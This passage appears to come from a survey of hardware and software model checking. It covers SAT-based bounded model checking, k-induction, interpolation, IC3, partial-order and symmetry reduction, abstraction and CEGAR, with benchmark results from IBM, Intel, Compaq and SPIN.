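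Multiplication was still hard for the solver, which took about a second for each of the lowest bits and three to four minutes for each of the highest ones.

Clarke and colleagues then tried five control circuits from a PowerPC microprocessor that Motorola was designing. The circuits had 209 to 371 latches, of which 23 to 150 could affect the property being checked. They checked twenty assertions, which are conditions that should always hold, and most of these had been written into the design by its engineers. SMV had an hour per assertion and finished one, on the circuit with 23 relevant latches. The SAT solvers had 15 minutes per run and settled sixteen, of which four were inductive and twelve had counterexamples of at most two steps.

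However, the designers found that none of the twelve counterexamples was a real bug. The experiment had let each circuit receive any input, including ones the rest of the processor never sends. Clarke and colleagues add that SMV might have finished more of the checks with accurate limits on the inputs, and that random simulation would probably have found the same violations quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that bounded model checking is fast than that it can find subtle errors.

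The survey collects three comparisons from industry:

| Designs | Bounds k | Finished by the BDD checker | Finished by the SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 13 designs with known bugs | 5 to 38 | 10 | 10 (GRASP, tuned for BMC), 13 (Chaff) |
| Intel, 17 circuits | 5 to 60 | 10 | 14 |
| Compaq, 8 checks on the memory system of an Alpha processor | 25 to 144 | 8 | 8 |

BDDs outperformed SAT solvers most clearly in the IBM experiment. IBM's BDD checker, RuleBase, solved three designs on which GRASP failed even after tuning, the fastest in 60 seconds. GRASP solved three designs on which RuleBase failed. Chaff later solved all thirteen designs without tuning, each one faster than RuleBase. In the Intel experiment, the SAT-based tool was faster on every circuit that both tools finished, but the BDD checker could do better when someone chose its variable order by hand.

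In the Compaq results, the SAT solver's advantage over SMV was much smaller for a deep bug than for a shallow one. At k = 25, the SAT solver took 85 seconds and SMV took 62,280, more than 700 times as long. At k = 144, the SAT solver took 10,820 seconds and SMV took 44,550, about four times as long. According to Biere and colleagues, solvers of the time could not usually reach bugs more than 80 steps deep in a typical hardware design. They also found little correlation between how hard a problem is for SAT solvers and how hard it is for BDDs. Some companies ran both kinds of tool in parallel and stopped one as soon as the other finished.

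### What a bound leaves open

If the solver finds no counterexample at bound k, a bad state could still be k + 1 steps away. For example, a 32-bit counter might start at 0, add 2 at every step, and return to 0 after the largest even number. If the bad state is 7, the counter never reaches it, because it only takes even values. But bounded model checking with k = 100 shows only that the counter doesn't reach 7 in its first 100 steps.

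Finding no violation within k steps proves the property if k is at least the diameter, the smallest number of steps within which the system can reach all its reachable states. (Some definitions use the distance between any two states instead of the distance from the initial ones.) For the lock with n processes, the diameter is n + 1, because the states furthest from the start have one process in its critical section and all the others waiting. With thirty processes, the lock has 17 billion reachable states but a diameter of 31. The counter that adds 2 has a diameter of 2³¹ − 1, about two billion, so no solver could handle the unrolled formula.

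Computing the diameter is also hard. To show that d steps are enough, we have to show that *for every* path of d + 1 steps from an initial state, *there is* a path of at most d steps to the same state. A SAT solver only checks whether there is an assignment that satisfies a formula, so it can't answer a question that combines "for every" with "there is". The 1999 paper conjectures that expressing the diameter requires a quantified Boolean formula, which can contain both, and reports that no efficient procedure for such formulas was known.

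A SAT solver can compute an upper limit instead, called the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. For each k, it looks for a path that satisfies

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (sᵢ ≠ sⱼ for all i < j)

If every path of k steps repeats a state, every reachable state is fewer than k steps from the start, because a shortest path never repeats a state. This limit on the search depth can be far higher than necessary. The two-process lock has a diameter of 3 but a recurrence diameter of 6. If every state can follow every other, the diameter is 1, but a path can visit all the states before it has to repeat one.

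The limit is low enough to use in some designs. One test circuit in the 1999 paper rotates the contents of a set of registers, and its recurrence diameter equals the number of registers. With ten registers, PROVER established that limit in one second and proved the property in 55 seconds. The survey also describes an analysis by Baumgartner, Kuehlmann and Abraham that estimates the diameter from a circuit's structure by recognising parts such as memories and queues. The estimate was as low as 20 for many designs.

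### k-induction

Ordinary induction, which shows that P is inductive, assumes only that P is true in the current state. k-induction assumes that P has been true for k states in a row. The method, which the survey credits to Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, needs two checks. The first is bounded model checking up to k − 1 steps. The second is that no values satisfy

P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

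The initial states don't appear in the second check, so it covers runs of any length.

For the correct lock with two processes, "not both critical" is not inductive because of the unreachable state (C, W, free). The second check also fails for k = 2, since (C, I, free) can lead to (C, W, free). But only a state with both processes in their critical sections can lead to (C, I, free). No three good states in a row can therefore lead to a violation, so k = 3 proves the property without anyone having to find the stronger condition about the lock being busy. But each extra process makes this chain one state longer, so thirty processes need k = 31.

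Suppose the processes may also do nothing for a step. The system can then stay in (C, W, free) for any number of steps before the violation, so the second check fails for every k. Requiring all the states to be different solves this problem, and for every true property of a finite system, some k is then large enough. But the number of these constraints grows with the square of k, and k can be impractically large. The counter that adds 2 can pass through all the other odd numbers before it reaches 7, so k-induction needs k = 2³¹.

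Ordinary induction, the case k = 1, is at least quick to try. In the PowerPC experiment, nearly every such check took less than a second, so Clarke and colleagues recommend trying it before looking for counterexamples.

### Interpolation

A SAT solver that finds no solution can also produce a proof that there is none. McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, uses these proofs to compute a set that contains all the reachable states but may be simpler. The method splits the unrolled formula after its first step:

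- A = I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁)
- B = T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

If A ∧ B has no solution, there is a formula J, called an interpolant, such that A implies J, J ∧ B has no solution, and J contains only variables that A and B share. The shared variables are those of s₁, so J describes a set of states. This set contains every state reachable in one step from an initial state, and no state in it can reach a bad state within k − 1 steps. A program can extract J from the solver's proof in time proportional to the proof's length.

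The method then adds J to the initial states and repeats the computation. When a new interpolant adds no states, the set is closed under T, so it is an inductive invariant that implies P. If A ∧ B becomes satisfiable after the set has grown, the counterexample may start from an unreachable state that J added, so the method starts again with a larger k.

For the counter that adds 2, with k = 1, A implies s₁ = 2 and B implies s₁ = 7. The lowest bits of 2 and 7 differ, so "the lowest bit is 0" is an interpolant. The next round adds no states, because adding 2 never changes the lowest bit. The proof therefore takes two rounds, whereas an exact search would need about two billion.

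The result depends on which proof the solver finds. The numbers 2 and 7 also differ in the bit worth 4, so "that bit is 0" is an interpolant too. With that interpolant, the set grows until it includes 5, from which the counter reaches 7, and the method has to start again with k = 2. *Unbounded Model Checking*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides, lists among the method's weaknesses that it is hard to guide and doesn't reuse information from one unrolling to the next.

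McMillan reports that interpolation was far more efficient than BDD-based checking on a set of large industrial circuits, and that it did well against other SAT-based methods on true properties. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (Beyer, Lee and Wendler, 2025) still rates the algorithm as state of the art for hardware.

### IC3

IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), builds an inductive invariant one clause at a time and never unrolls the transition relation. The name stands for "Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness". *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) compares it to how people prove things about systems, by collecting many small lemmas that each rely on earlier ones.

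The algorithm keeps a list of conditions F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames. Each Fᵢ is true in every state that the system can reach within i steps, and possibly in others. The frames always satisfy four rules:

- F₀ = I
- Fᵢ ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁
- Fᵢ ⇒ P
- Fᵢ(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁(s′)

If two neighbouring frames Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁ are equal, the proof is finished. By the last rule, no transition then leaves Fᵢ. Fᵢ also contains the initial states and implies P, so it is an inductive invariant that proves the property. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2026) show an efficient way to detect equal frames. Since Fᵢ has all the clauses of Fᵢ₊₁, the program stores only the extra clauses for each frame and stops when a frame has none.

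To extend the list, the solver looks for a state s in the last frame that can lead to a bad state in one step. If there is none, IC3 adds a new frame and copies clauses forward wherever the fourth rule allows. If there is one, IC3 tries to rule out s with a clause that s makes false. If another state in the frame leads to s, IC3 has to rule out that state first. If this chain of predecessors reaches an initial state, it is a counterexample.

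For the counter that adds 2, F₁ starts as P, "the value is not 7". The solver finds s = 5, which can lead to 7. The statement "the value is not 5" is a clause with 32 literals, one for each bit. IC3 could simply add it, but ruling out states one at a time would take about two billion clauses. It looks for a shorter clause in three steps:

1. It tests whether transitions preserve "not 5". They don't, because 3 leads to 5.
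2. It keeps only the literals that "not 5" and "not 3" have in common. The clause that remains rules out 1, 3, 5 and 7. Transitions don't preserve it either, because the largest 32-bit number leads to 1.
3. It keeps only the literals that this clause shares with "not the largest number". One is left, "the lowest bit is 0".

The initial state satisfies this last clause and every transition preserves it, so it is true in every reachable state. The clause also rules out two billion states, including every state that leads to 7.

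Each query contains a single copy of T, so the queries are easy to solve and IC3 can make very many of them. Bradley lists 28 problems from the 2010 hardware model checking competition that IC3 and at most two other entrants solved. On one of them, IC3 made 753,335 queries in 178 seconds and ended with a proof of 1,723 clauses. IC3 came third overall in that competition, against tools that combined several methods. A variant that spent less effort on shortening the clauses solved 31 fewer problems. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley considers IC3 often worse than bounded model checking at finding bugs quickly, although industrial users have found deep bugs with it that other formal methods missed.

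### What the solvers need from a system

All these methods rely on the solver deducing many values from each choice, which works best when each constraint involves few variables. A clause with three literals forces a value once two of them are false, while a clause with a hundred literals does so only once 99 are false. In most circuits, each register depends directly on only a few others, which lets a model checker shorten the formula. For the last state of the unrolled run, the formula needs only the variables that occur in P, for the state before it only those that feed into them, and so on backwards. In the PowerPC circuits, the savings disappeared at around ten steps, by which time the formula included nearly every relevant variable. In a neural network, going back through a single layer is usually enough to include every variable.

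A formula's length alone doesn't determine how hard it is to solve. Four of the PowerPC assertions remained undecided, although their formulas had only 5,554 to 16,814 variables at the last bound the solvers completed. For one of them, the solver took 72 seconds at k = 4 and failed to finish k = 5 within 15 minutes. The PowerPC formulas described only a few steps, but each extra step added choices that the solver had to combine with all the earlier ones. Bounded model checking is therefore most useful when counterexamples are short.

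A full proof with IC3 also needs an invariant that is a reasonably short list of clauses. The 24 proofs in Bradley's table have between 262 and 3,372 clauses, on problems most other entrants failed to solve, so such invariants are evidently common in hardware. But some simple systems don't have one. Suppose 32 bits all start at 0 and each transition flips any two of them. The number of ones is always even, so the system never reaches a state with exactly one 1. It could reach such a state from any state with an odd number of ones, so an inductive invariant that proves the property must rule out every odd state and allow every even one. Writing that condition as clauses takes one clause for each of the 2³¹ odd states, while a BDD represents it with 63 tests.

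## How do partial-order and symmetry reduction avoid redundant states?

Partial-order reduction and symmetry reduction let a model checker skip some reachable states, because the states it does visit would reveal the same errors. BDDs and SAT solvers instead let it cover all the reachable states without listing them. Both reductions need a system with several components, such as the processes in a communication protocol. Partial-order reduction relies on actions that give the same result in any order, and symmetry reduction relies on interchangeable components. Researchers first developed both reductions for explicit search, where every skipped state saves memory.

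### Independent actions

In the lock with two processes, either process can start waiting first. The system passes through (W, I, free) in one case and (I, W, free) in the other, but both paths lead to (W, W, free).

Two actions are independent if, in every state where both are possible, neither makes the other impossible and both orders lead to the same state. Otherwise, they are dependent. For example, when two processes each start waiting, their actions are independent. When two waiting processes each try to enter their critical sections, their actions are dependent, because the process that enters first makes the lock busy.

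Holzmann and Peled's *An Improvement in Formal Verification* gives examples of dependent and independent operations on message queues. Two processes that send to the same queue are dependent even if there is room for both messages, because the order of the messages depends on which process sends first. But a send and a receive on the same queue are independent whenever both are possible, because the send adds a message at the back and the receive removes one from the front.

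Suppose n processes each make one move, and all the moves are independent. The moves can happen in n! orders. The state at any moment depends only on which processes have moved, so there are 2ⁿ states. Each order passes through n + 1 of these states, and all orders end in the same state.

| Independent actions | Orders | States | States on one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 11 |
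| 30 | about 2.7 × 10³² | about 1.1 billion | 31 |

A search that stores visited states has to process 2ⁿ of them. Some newer tools are stateless, meaning they keep only the current run in memory, and without a reduction they would go through all n! orders.

Most systems mix independent and dependent actions. If one process writes a variable and two others each read it, the three actions can happen in six orders. The reads are independent, so the result depends only on which of them come before the write, and only four cases need exploring. Two runs belong to the same case if we can turn one into the other by swapping neighbouring independent actions. Each case fixes only the order of the dependent actions, which is a partial order and gives the method its name.

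### Which actions to explore

At each state, a reduced search follows only some of the possible actions, known as the ample set. The checker has to choose this set without first building the full state graph, or it would save nothing. Valmari's version, published in 1989, uses stubborn sets, Godefroid's uses persistent sets, and Peled's uses ample sets. Their exact conditions differ somewhat. *Combining Software and Hardware Verification Techniques* (Kurshan, Levin and colleagues, 2002) lists four conditions for ample sets, and dropping any one can make the checker miss an error.

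The ample set in a state is empty only if no action is possible there. Without this condition, the search could stop at the initial state and report no errors.

**In any run of the full system from this state, no action that depends on a member of the ample set happens before some member of the ample set does.** Suppose process 1 can receive either message a or message b, and only a has arrived. Receiving a is the only thing process 1 can do now, but it can't be the whole ample set, because process 2 could send b first and process 1 could then receive b instead. A search that always receives a immediately would miss those runs.

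**If the ample set leaves out any possible action, its members must all be invisible.** An action is visible if it can change whether some condition in the property is true. Suppose x and y start at 0, one process sets x to 1, another sets y to 1, and the bad state has x = 1 and y = 0. The two actions are independent, but the system passes through the bad state only if x changes first. Both actions are visible, so the search has to follow both.

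**Every cycle in the reduced graph must contain a state at which the search follows all available actions.** Suppose process 1 only switches a private bit on and off, and process 2 has a single action that leads to a bad state. Switching the bit is invisible and independent of process 2's action, so it satisfies the other three conditions on its own. If the search only switched the bit, it would return to its starting state after two steps and finish without trying process 2's action.

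Together, these conditions guarantee that the reduced search doesn't miss a violation. If a run of the full system from state s contains a member of the ample set, all the actions before the first such member are independent of it, so we can move it to the front. If the run contains none, every action in it is independent of the ample set, so we can insert a member at the front. The action we move or insert is invisible, so the new run goes through the same changes in the truth of the property's conditions. The search explores the first step of this new run, and the same argument applies at the next state. The condition on cycles ensures that the search eventually takes every action it has postponed.

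The original run and the new one may stay in a given situation for different numbers of steps, so the property must not depend on the number of steps. The property in the pipeline experiment compared registers exactly two and three cycles ahead, so the method does not apply to it.

A depth-first search can test for cycles with little computation. A cycle closes when an action leads back to a state on the current path, so if a candidate ample set contains such an action, the checker tries the actions of another process. If every candidate fails, it follows all possible actions. Peled's survey *Ten Years of Partial Order Reduction* notes that for safety properties, it is enough for one action in the set to lead to a state that is not on the current path.

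### Results in SPIN

Holzmann and Peled added partial-order reduction to SPIN, a model checker for protocols and concurrent software. Their version does most of the analysis before the search starts. It marks a statement as safe if it uses only a process's own variables, or if it sends to a queue that no other process sends to, or receives from a queue that no other process receives from. During the search, SPIN first tries processes whose next statements are all safe, a check that takes little more than a table lookup.

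| Model | States, full search | States, reduced search | Time in seconds, full and reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election, 5 processes | 45,885 | 79 | 8.1 and 0.1 |
| Telephone switch | 3,918,286 | 391,534 | 630.6 and 30.6 |
| File transfer protocol | 417,321 | 53,244 | 73.2 and 6.8 |
| Cache coherence protocol | 91,920 | 16,279 | 14.4 and 1.7 |
| Artificial model, all actions local | 100,001 | 47 | 13.2 and under 0.1 |
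| Artificial model, all actions global | 100,001 | 100,001 | 14.5 and 16.7 |

In the leader election protocol, the processes form a ring and each queue has one sender and one receiver, so all the statements are safe. The reduced search visited 79 states through 79 transitions, which is essentially a single run. The telephone switch, the file transfer protocol and the cache protocol are more typical, with reductions by factors of about six to ten. In the model where every action affects shared data, the reduction saved nothing and added about 15% to the running time.

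A decision made before the search can't use information that appears only during it. For example, if several processes share an array, two accesses may be independent because they use different positions, but the positions may not be known in advance. Holzmann and Peled compared their method with one by Godefroid that does its analysis during the search. On the telephone switch, Godefroid's method visited fewer states (267,204) but took 131.4 seconds, more than four times as long.

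The way a model is written can affect the number of states searched more than the reduction algorithm does. Holzmann and Peled had an older model of the IEEE 802.2 link protocol in which several processes sent to the same input queues. It had 1,851,049 reachable states, which partial-order reduction cut to 111,159. When they gave each sender its own queue, the full search had 19,407 states and the reduced search had 2,000. The change made many actions independent without adding information about the protocol.

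The savings also depend on the property being checked. Peled reports that they shrink rapidly as the number of visible actions grows, because the search has to follow every possible action more often. Some properties allow a partial remedy. For example, if the property is that q always holds once p has occurred, then after p occurs, only actions that can change q need to count as visible.

More recent tools apply the method directly to programs. *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (Rodríguez, Sousa and colleagues, 2015) combines it with a way to recognise when different runs have reached the same state, so the search can stop one of them. *Symbolic Partial-Order Execution for Testing Multi-Threaded Programs* (Schemmel, Büning and colleagues, 2020) builds on this approach. Its tool found nine bugs in memcached, a widely used caching server, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed them.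 The tool considers different orders only for synchronisation operations such as taking or releasing a lock. It can ignore the order of ordinary memory accesses because, in C, conflicting unsynchronised accesses are an error, which the tool detects separately.

### Why synchronous systems gain nothing

When thirty registers of a synchronous circuit change on the same clock signal, the circuit goes from the old state to the new one in a single transition. The billion or so states in which only some of the registers have changed never occur, so partial-order reduction has no intermediate states to skip.

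A circuit may still have a choice of inputs at each step, but two inputs commute only if the circuit ends in the same state whichever comes first. Even a simple shift register stores its inputs in the order they arrive. Partial-order reduction therefore suits software and protocols, where components usually move one at a time. In *Partial-Order Reduction in Symbolic State-Space Exploration*, Alur, Brayton and colleagues describe two schools that grew out of this difference. One used partial-order methods and depth-first search on asynchronous protocols, and the other used BDDs and breadth-first search on synchronous hardware.

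Partial-order reduction can be combined with BDD-based search on systems whose components move one at a time. The main obstacle is the condition on cycles, because a BDD-based search handles whole sets of states and has no current path to check. One solution is to assume that a cycle has closed whenever a step leads to a state the search has already reached. This is safe, but the search may follow more actions than necessary.

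Kurshan and colleagues use a compiler to remove the need for cycle detection during the search. When the whole system goes through a cycle, each process that moves also goes through a cycle of its own, which the compiler can find in the program text. The compiler marks at least one action in each process's cycles and allows a marked action into an ample set only if the set contains every action possible in that state. It builds these restrictions into the transition relation, so the BDD checker doesn't have to change. On some designs that combine hardware and software, BDDs or partial-order reduction alone ran out of memory, but the combination finished.

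### Interchangeable components

An automorphism of a transition system is a one-to-one mapping h of the set of states onto itself such that h maps initial states to initial states, and s′ can follow s exactly when h(s′) can follow h(s). In the lock example, swapping the two processes is an automorphism, which maps (C, W, busy) to (W, C, busy).

A symmetry group is a set of automorphisms that is closed under composition and inverses. The orbit of a state is the set of all states that the group maps it to. The quotient is the smaller transition system with one state for each orbit.

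Take the lock with three processes, which has 20 reachable states. Its symmetry group contains all 3! = 6 ways of reordering the processes. To get one representative for each orbit, we can sort the processes' positions alphabetically. From (I, I, I, free), any of the three processes can start waiting, which gives (W, I, I, free), (I, W, I, free) or (I, I, W, free). All three become (I, I, W, free) when sorted, so the checker stores one state instead of three. The search continues in the same way:

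| Steps from the start | Representative | States in its orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (I, I, I, free) | 1 |
| 1 | (I, I, W, free) | 3 |
| 2 | (C, I, I, busy) | 3 |
| 2 | (I, W, W, free) | 3 |
| 3 | (C, I, W, busy) | 6 |
| 3 | (W, W, W, free) | 1 |
| 4 | (C, W, W, busy) | 3 |

The seven orbits cover all 20 states. An orbit can't have more states than the group has members, so with n interchangeable components the search shrinks by a factor of at most n!. For three processes that limit is 6, but only the orbit of (C, I, W, busy) has that many states, because its processes are all in different positions. Overall, the search shrinks by a factor of 20/7, or about 2.9.

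With n processes, the orbit depends only on whether the lock is busy and how many processes are waiting, so there are 2n + 1 orbits. For thirty processes, this leaves 61 states instead of 17 billion. The reduction is by a factor of about 280 million, far below 30!, because thirty processes with three positions each cannot all be in different positions.

If each of the n components has many possible states, the reduction factor is closer to n!, but many more states remain. Ten interchangeable components with 100 states each have 10²⁰ combinations. Symmetry reduction cuts these by a factor of over two million, to about 4 × 10¹³.

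The search remains correct because automorphisms preserve runs. If a run from s reaches a bad state, applying h to every state in it gives a run from h(s), so the checker can replace any state with its representative without losing an error. But the stored states don't always form a real run. The table contains a step from (I, I, W, free) to (C, I, I, busy), as if process 3 was waiting and then process 1 entered. To print a usable counterexample, the tool has to undo the reordering at each step.

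The size of the symmetry group depends on how the components are connected. Clarke, Emerson and colleagues show in *Symmetry Reductions in Model Checking* how to find symmetries from a graph of which processes share which variables. Processes in a ring can usually only be rotated, so their group has n members, compared with n! for fully interchangeable processes. For ten processes, this limits the saving to a factor of 10 instead of 3,628,800. Unlike partial-order reduction, symmetry reduction also works for synchronous systems, because identical components can be swapped even if they all move at once.

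### The property must be symmetric too

Symmetry reduction gives correct answers only if the automorphisms also preserve the property. Swapping processes does not affect "no two processes are critical at once", but it changes "process 3 is never critical". The second property is false for the correct lock. However, sorting always puts C first, so process 3 is not critical in any of the seven representatives, and a checker that tested only those would wrongly report that the property holds.

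The checker can still use the automorphisms that preserve this property. Swapping processes 1 and 2 is one, because it leaves "process 3 is never critical" unchanged. The group then has only two members, so the reduced search has 13 states instead of seven.

### The cost of finding a representative

Sorting works for the lock because each process has only a position. Often the components also refer to one another. In a multiprocessor, for example, the memory may record which processor has a copy of a value, so swapping processors 1 and 2 also means swapping 1 and 2 in those records. If every process stores a list of other processes, the state is a graph, with an arrow from each process to those on its list. Two states are in the same orbit exactly when one graph is a relabelled copy of the other. Deciding this is the graph isomorphism problem, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

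Clarke and colleagues prove that deciding whether two states are in the same orbit is equivalent to a group theory problem that is at least as hard as graph isomorphism but not known to be NP-complete. A checker usually also needs a fixed representative of each orbit, and finding the lexicographically first state in an orbit is NP-hard.

One recommendation is to use symmetry groups for which it is easy to check whether two states are equivalent. If the group contains every reordering of the components, and the state holds one value for each, the checker can sort the values in both states and compare the results. For a ring of n components, it can try all n rotations. The check is also easy for groups generated by swapping pairs of components, and for certain combinations of easy groups.

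The checker can also avoid the problem by keeping more than one representative for each orbit. This is safe because every state it keeps is equivalent to a reachable one, and the only drawback is a smaller reduction. In *Better Verification Through Symmetry*, Ip and Dill (1993) tested both options in Murphi, an explicit-state model checker from Stanford University. They used the cache coherence protocol of the DASH multiprocessor, which keeps processors from reading outdated copies of shared data. Their model had one memory address that held a single bit.

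| Processors | Full search | One representative per orbit | A few representatives per orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,694 states, 12 seconds | 425 states, 48 seconds | 429 states, 7 seconds |
| 3 | 91,254 states, 23 minutes | 7,741 states, 4.5 hours | 9,002 states, 13 minutes |
| 4 | ran out of memory at 80 MB | unfinished after 36 hours | 206,169 states, 36 hours |

The three processors and the two data values were each interchangeable, so symmetry could reduce the number of states by at most a factor of 3! × 2! = 12. Storing one representative per orbit reduced it by a factor of 11.8, but this search was much slower than the full search because it tried every reordering of every state. A faster version sorted only part of each state and applied one of the resulting orders to the rest. It stored about 16% more states than the one-representative search and took a twentieth of the time.

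Murphi also needs a way to identify a model's symmetries, so Ip and Dill added a data type called a scalarset for names, such as processor numbers, whose order doesn't matter. A program can copy these values, compare them for equality and use them to index arrays, but it can't do arithmetic with them or test which is larger. The compiler rejects a rule such as "the waiting process with the lowest number goes first" because it would break the symmetry. These restrictions guarantee that every reordering of the values is an automorphism, so users don't have to prove it for each model.

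Scalarsets can make an infinite search finite. If a protocol only stores and forwards data, all data values are interchangeable, so a state's orbit depends only on which parts of the state hold equal values. Adding more values than a single state can hold creates no new orbits. For the cache protocol, Ip and Dill put that limit at the number of processors plus one, multiplied by the number of addresses. With three processors and one address, checking four data values covers any number of values.

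*On Combining Symmetry Reduction and Symbolic Representation for Efficient Model Checking* explains that a checker combining symmetry with BDDs would normally need a diagram for all pairs of states that share an orbit. Clarke and colleagues avoided this by keeping several representatives per orbit in their tool SYMM. They tested it on the arbiter of the IEEE Futurebus standard, in which modules with the same priority are interchangeable. SYMM kept the states in which the winner was the first module of its priority class, so it could find a representative with a single swap.

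With ten modules of equal priority, symmetry reduction cut the largest BDD from 1,369,705 nodes to 27,671 and the time from 163 seconds to 37. With 24 modules in two priority classes, the check took 198 seconds with symmetry reduction and didn't finish in the time allowed without it. Dividing the modules into classes made the symmetry group smaller, because modules from different classes could not be swapped.

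If no two components are alike, a system may have only the trivial automorphism, which leaves every state unchanged. Every orbit then contains a single state, and the quotient is as large as the original system. In *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry*, Sistla and Godefroid identify this as one of two practical obstacles to symmetry reduction. The other is properties that distinguish between symmetric states. They propose a compact representation that can handle both.

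## What did the classical successes depend on?

Researchers have usually reported progress against state explosion as the number of states in the largest system they could verify. That number rose from 20 in 1983 to more than 10¹³⁰⁰ in 1994. But it is a poor measure of how hard a system is to verify, because it depends mostly on how much data the system stores. The records came from systems whose structure suited the technique used to verify them. The largest of these systems also needed abstraction, which simplifies a system before the search begins.

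### From 20 states to 10¹³⁰⁰

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, trace the records up to their own:

| Year | States | System | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 20 | Alternating bit protocol, which resends each message until the receiver confirms it | Explicit search |
| Mid-1980s | Several thousand | Small protocols and circuits | Explicit search, with special languages for describing the system |
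| 1990 | Over 10²⁰ | Pipeline circuit | BDDs |
| 1991 | Over 10¹⁰⁰ | Pipeline with 8 registers of 32 bits | BDDs with a split transition relation |
| 1994 | Over 10¹³⁰⁰ | Pipeline with 64 registers of 64 bits | BDDs with abstraction |

The first four counts are of states that the checker itself covered. For the 1994 record, the checker instead searched a simplified circuit with three registers, and the result carried over to the full circuit. The figure of 10¹³⁰⁰ is therefore the number of states in the full circuit, and the checker searched far fewer.

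The three records since 1990 are for versions of the same pipeline, and most of the growth came from its register file. Sixty-four 64-bit registers hold 4,096 bits, which have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations, or about 10¹²³³. Nearly all of the record state count therefore comes from the possible contents of a small memory.

The 1994 check took just under six and a half hours. When Clarke and his co-authors also split the proof into parts, it took less than 25 minutes on a Sun 3/60. The 1991 circuit had taken about four and a half hours on a faster workstation. The 1994 circuit has over 10¹¹⁰⁰ times as many states, but checking it with the split proof took less than a tenth of the time.

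### Why state counts are misleading

Suppose we add a 64-bit register that never changes its initial value to the two-process lock. The lock's 8 reachable states become 8 × 2⁶⁴, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰, enough to match the 1990 record. However, the BDD of the reachable set stays the same, because every register value is possible. The BDD of the transition relation grows by only 192 tests. A SAT-based checker can leave the register out of its formula because the property doesn't depend on it.

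Real designs behave the same way. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) compared several model checkers on a transmitter that stores a word and sends it one bit at a time. A longer word multiplies the number of states but hardly affects the work of checking, because the circuit does no arithmetic on the word. Three conventional checkers finished all ten versions in under a second.

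A system with far fewer states can be much harder to verify. The 1994 paper also describes a 16-bit multiplier that adds shifted copies of one factor. Its registers hold about 50 bits, or roughly 10¹⁵ combinations, but the researchers could not verify it directly because the BDDs for multiplication are too large.

SAT-based results have the same problem. *Turing Lecture* (Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis) describes a circuit with 9,510 latches, which could have up to 2⁹⁵¹⁰ states. Bounded model checking found its shortest bug, 37 steps deep, in 69 seconds. Finding that bug quickly doesn't mean that a true property of the circuit would have been easy to prove.

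### Abstraction

An abstraction groups the states of a system into classes and treats each class as a single state. Let h be the function that gives the class of each state. The abstract system has these initial states and transitions:

- A class a is initial if some initial state s has h(s) = a.
- Class b can follow class a if some state in a has a successor in b.

Every run of the original system then corresponds to a run of the abstract one. The abstraction is therefore sound, meaning that if no abstract run reaches a class containing a bad state, no real run reaches a bad state. The converse doesn't hold, because the abstract system can also have runs that match no real run. If such a run reaches a class containing a bad state, it is called a spurious counterexample.

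The simplest abstraction drops variables. If a variable cannot influence the property, even indirectly, removing it does not change the answer. Kurshan's localization reduction goes further by keeping only the variables closest to the property and letting all the others take any value at every step. This adds behaviours, so a counterexample may be spurious. If it is, the checker has to put some variables back.

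Data abstraction keeps the variables but records less about their values. To verify the 16-bit multiplier, Clarke, Grumberg and Long replaced the second factor and the result with their remainders after division by m. This works because the remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers being added or multiplied. They kept every bit of the first factor, because its bits control when the circuit adds. They then showed that the result always has the right remainder unless the circuit reports an overflow.

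They repeated this for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two numbers below 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880 have the same five remainders. A 16-bit result is below 65,536, so the remainders determine it. The checks took less than half an hour in total. Each check is much easier than checking the full multiplication because a BDD that computes a remainder only has to keep track of m possible values at each level.

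A multiplier that always reported an overflow would also pass this test. The researchers ruled that out with another abstraction, which replaced each number with its length in bits. The product fits in 16 bits if the lengths of the factors add up to 16 or less, and overflows if they add up to 18 or more. This check took less than a minute, but it doesn't settle the case where the lengths add up to 17.

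The abstraction for the 64-register pipeline works because one addition involves only three registers. It maps every address to ra or rb (the sources), rc (the destination) or "some other register", so three registers can stand for the whole file. Each register then holds ca, cb, ca + cb or "something else", where ca and cb are the numbers being added. Because ra, rb, rc, ca and cb are parameters, stored in extra BDD variables that never change, a single check covers every choice of registers and every pair of numbers. The check's running time grew linearly with the number of registers and with their width, while the 1991 method's grew with the cube of the number of registers and the square of the width.

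Predicate abstraction groups states by the conditions they satisfy. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, take the conditions from the program. In their example, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program tests whether x < y, whether x = y and whether y = 2. The nine pairs of values fall into five classes. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same class because the only condition they satisfy is x = y. The number of classes depends only on the conditions, so the method also works if x and y have billions of possible values, or infinitely many.

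### Learning from false counterexamples

For the multiplier and the pipeline, somebody who understood the circuit had to choose the abstraction. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this in 2000 with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which repeats three steps:

1. Check the property on the abstract system. If it holds, it also holds on the real one, and the loop ends.
2. If the check finds an abstract counterexample, look for a real run that passes through the same classes. If there is one, report it as an error.
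3. If there is none, find the class where the real runs stop following the abstract one. Split that class so that the spurious counterexample disappears, then go back to step 1.

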